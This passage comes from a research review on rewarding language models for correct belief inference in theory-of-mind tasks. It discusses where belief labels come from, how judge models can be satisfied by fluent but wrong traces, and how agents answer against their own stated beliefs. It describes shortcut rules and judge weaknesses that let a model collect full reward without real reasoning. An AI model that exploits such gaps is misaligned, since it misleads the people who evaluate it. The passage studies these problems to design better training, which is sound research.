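| Education | 23.8 → 37.8 | 28.5 → 38.7 |

Culture was not among the subjects in the training data, so the improvement on culture is an encouraging sign of transfer. But Ruan and colleagues compared the trained model only with the same model before training. A model trained on the same conversations with a reward for the solution alone might have improved as much, so without that comparison we can't attribute the improvement to the belief reward.

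### Where the correct beliefs come from

Rewarding a model for inferring beliefs correctly requires a record of what those beliefs are. The programs that generate ToMi and ExploreToM already keep one for every character. BASIS gets its labels in a similar way, since a language model invented the user's mistaken belief and request before generating the conversation around them.

Real conversations don't have such a record. Ruan and colleagues had software experts examine 100 real coding sessions, and the experts found incomplete or incorrect instructions in 47 of them. They attributed 42 of these to the user's limited view, preferences or assumptions. Those judgements are sensible, but nobody can check them against what the user actually believed.

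People can label staged scenes by hand, but the work is slow. For *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labeled perceptions, beliefs, desires, intentions, decisions and actions in 590 simulated household scenes, each of which took 25 to 70 minutes to record. The reward measures how much the model's statements overlap with those labels, after a language model has converted both into short standard units. Overlap has the same weakness as partial credit in the story of the key, because a response can match nearly all the labels and still miss the one belief that matters.

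Labels generated from a template have a different weakness, because a shortcut rule may predict them as well as it predicts the answers. In stories where characters only leave, the earliest-leaver rule predicts every label correctly after every event, provided it gives the object's current location when nobody in the chain has left yet. A model using this rule would earn the full belief reward but still fail on stories where a character comes back.

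Rewarding the beliefs as well as the answer means that a shortcut must reproduce a whole record of beliefs to earn full reward. This rules out the last-container rule, but a rule that exploits the narrow range of events in the stories can still succeed. The only way to penalise that rule is to add stories with returns, secret watching or lies, which weakens the argument for changing the reward instead of the data.

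### What satisfies a judge

A judging model avoids the need for an exact label, but the reward then depends on what the judge can detect. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their content-scoring model with priority given to pairs in which a poor trace with the right answer was ranked below a good trace. The model agreed with human experts on 87.5 per cent of 200 pairs.

The judge still disagrees with experts in one case in eight, and reinforcement learning tends to make such errors matter more. If the judge overrates a certain kind of fluent but mistaken trace, training will produce more traces of that kind, and the judge's agreement with experts on the old traces is weak evidence that it will score the new ones correctly.

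The references used for scoring are also doubtful because OpenAI's o3 wrote them after receiving the answer marked correct. It could therefore have built a justification for a known conclusion, which the reward is supposed to discourage. If the answer key is wrong, the reference will justify the wrong answer.

One of Wu and colleagues' examples illustrates the danger. Isabella loves rainforests, and her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the question is where. The official answer is a museum tour, although the story includes nothing about Ethan's tastes. The trained model chose the museums on the grounds that Isabella was probably looking for a compromise with her mother, who isn't invited. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that Isabella would choose what she likes, and its answer counted as wrong. Wu and colleagues present the trained model's fluent trace as an example of human-like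 reasoning.

Short statements can have this problem too. In one of the reference rules that GPT-5-mini wrote for Oh and colleagues, Jackson will believe Benjamin thinks some corn is where Benjamin saw Charlotte put it. But Jackson left before Charlotte moved the corn, so he can't expect Benjamin to think that. Rewarding a model for agreeing with this rule would have taught it the wrong belief.

### A stated belief that the answer ignores

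A correct belief doesn't help if the model answers without using it. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, measured how often this happens. They studied an agent's beliefs about its own task, not about another mind, but the gap between what the model states and what it does is the same.

In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. It writes down which cups are still possible, then either lifts another cup or gives its answer. Before training, agents often wrote that several answers were possible and then gave one anyway. Across three models and three sets of tasks, they did this on 3 to 68 per cent of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and their list still had several entries.

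An outcome reward can't correct this reliably because a guess between two cups is right half the time. A judge given the cylinder's location can make things worse, because it may mark down the accurate statement that both cups are possible and reward the lucky guess that the cylinder is under cup 4.

Sin and colleagues instead used the task simulator to calculate the probability of each answer from only what the agent had seen, and rewarded the action that made sense given those probabilities. When cups 2 and 4 remain, lifting another cup gets a reward near zero and answering "cup 4" gets about −7, whether or not the cylinder is under cup 4. After training, agents' answers contradicted their own lists on only 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of the relevant turns.

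The reward didn't depend on what the agents wrote in their lists, and the lists didn't become consistently more accurate. The agents did get better at acting on what they wrote. Connecting a belief to an action can evidently be a separate skill from having the right belief, and rewarding only the stated belief could leave that connection untrained.

The method doesn't carry over directly to belief stories. An answer about the cups can be right by luck when the evidence doesn't settle it. In the story of the key, the evidence does settle what Omar believes, so rewarding the answer it supports is the same as the ordinary outcome reward. That reward would not stop a model from writing a correct record for Omar and then naming the last container.

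BASIS offers some evidence that models can use information about a user's belief when they have it. Solutions generally improved when the prompt included the user's true belief and background, and got worse on average when it included those from a different case. But the experimenters supplied this information, and a model may treat notes it wrote itself differently.

A more reliable approach is to have a program, rather than the model, work out the answer from the model's records, as in HopTrace, the method of You and colleagues. Training could work the same way, with the question hidden until the record is complete. The model would then have to record everyone's beliefs, because the question could be about any of them, and an ordinary reward for the answer would in effect reward the record.

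### Separating the reward from the data

Whether the training stories or the reward is more to blame is still unsettled. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with both kinds of reward on both kinds of data, then test every version on the same held-out conflict items. The two possibilities predict different patterns of accuracy on that test:

| Training stories | Reward | If the data matter most | If the reward matters most |
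|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a shortcut | answers only | low | low |
| Allow a shortcut | answers and beliefs | low | high |
| Cleaned | answers only | high | low |
| Cleaned | answers and beliefs | high | high |

None of the studies above makes this comparison. Zhong and colleagues compared rewards only on data that had passed their audit, and Wu and colleagues compared them only on one deliberately difficult collection. Ruan and colleagues did not vary the reward.

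The experiment would also need a third reward, given for a complete record in the right format whether or not the recorded beliefs are correct. Oh and colleagues' models improved with a reward that never checked their rules, and trace length made a large difference in one of Wu and colleagues' models. Without this control, an improvement from the belief reward could come from the model writing more, or in a more orderly way.

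The shortcut-prone stories should include two kinds. In the first, the last-container rule gives the right final answer but the wrong beliefs along the way, as in the story of the key. In the second, characters only leave, so a rule about departures also gets the beliefs right. A belief reward ought to help with the first kind and make little difference with the second. ExploreToM's program could supply the labels for both.
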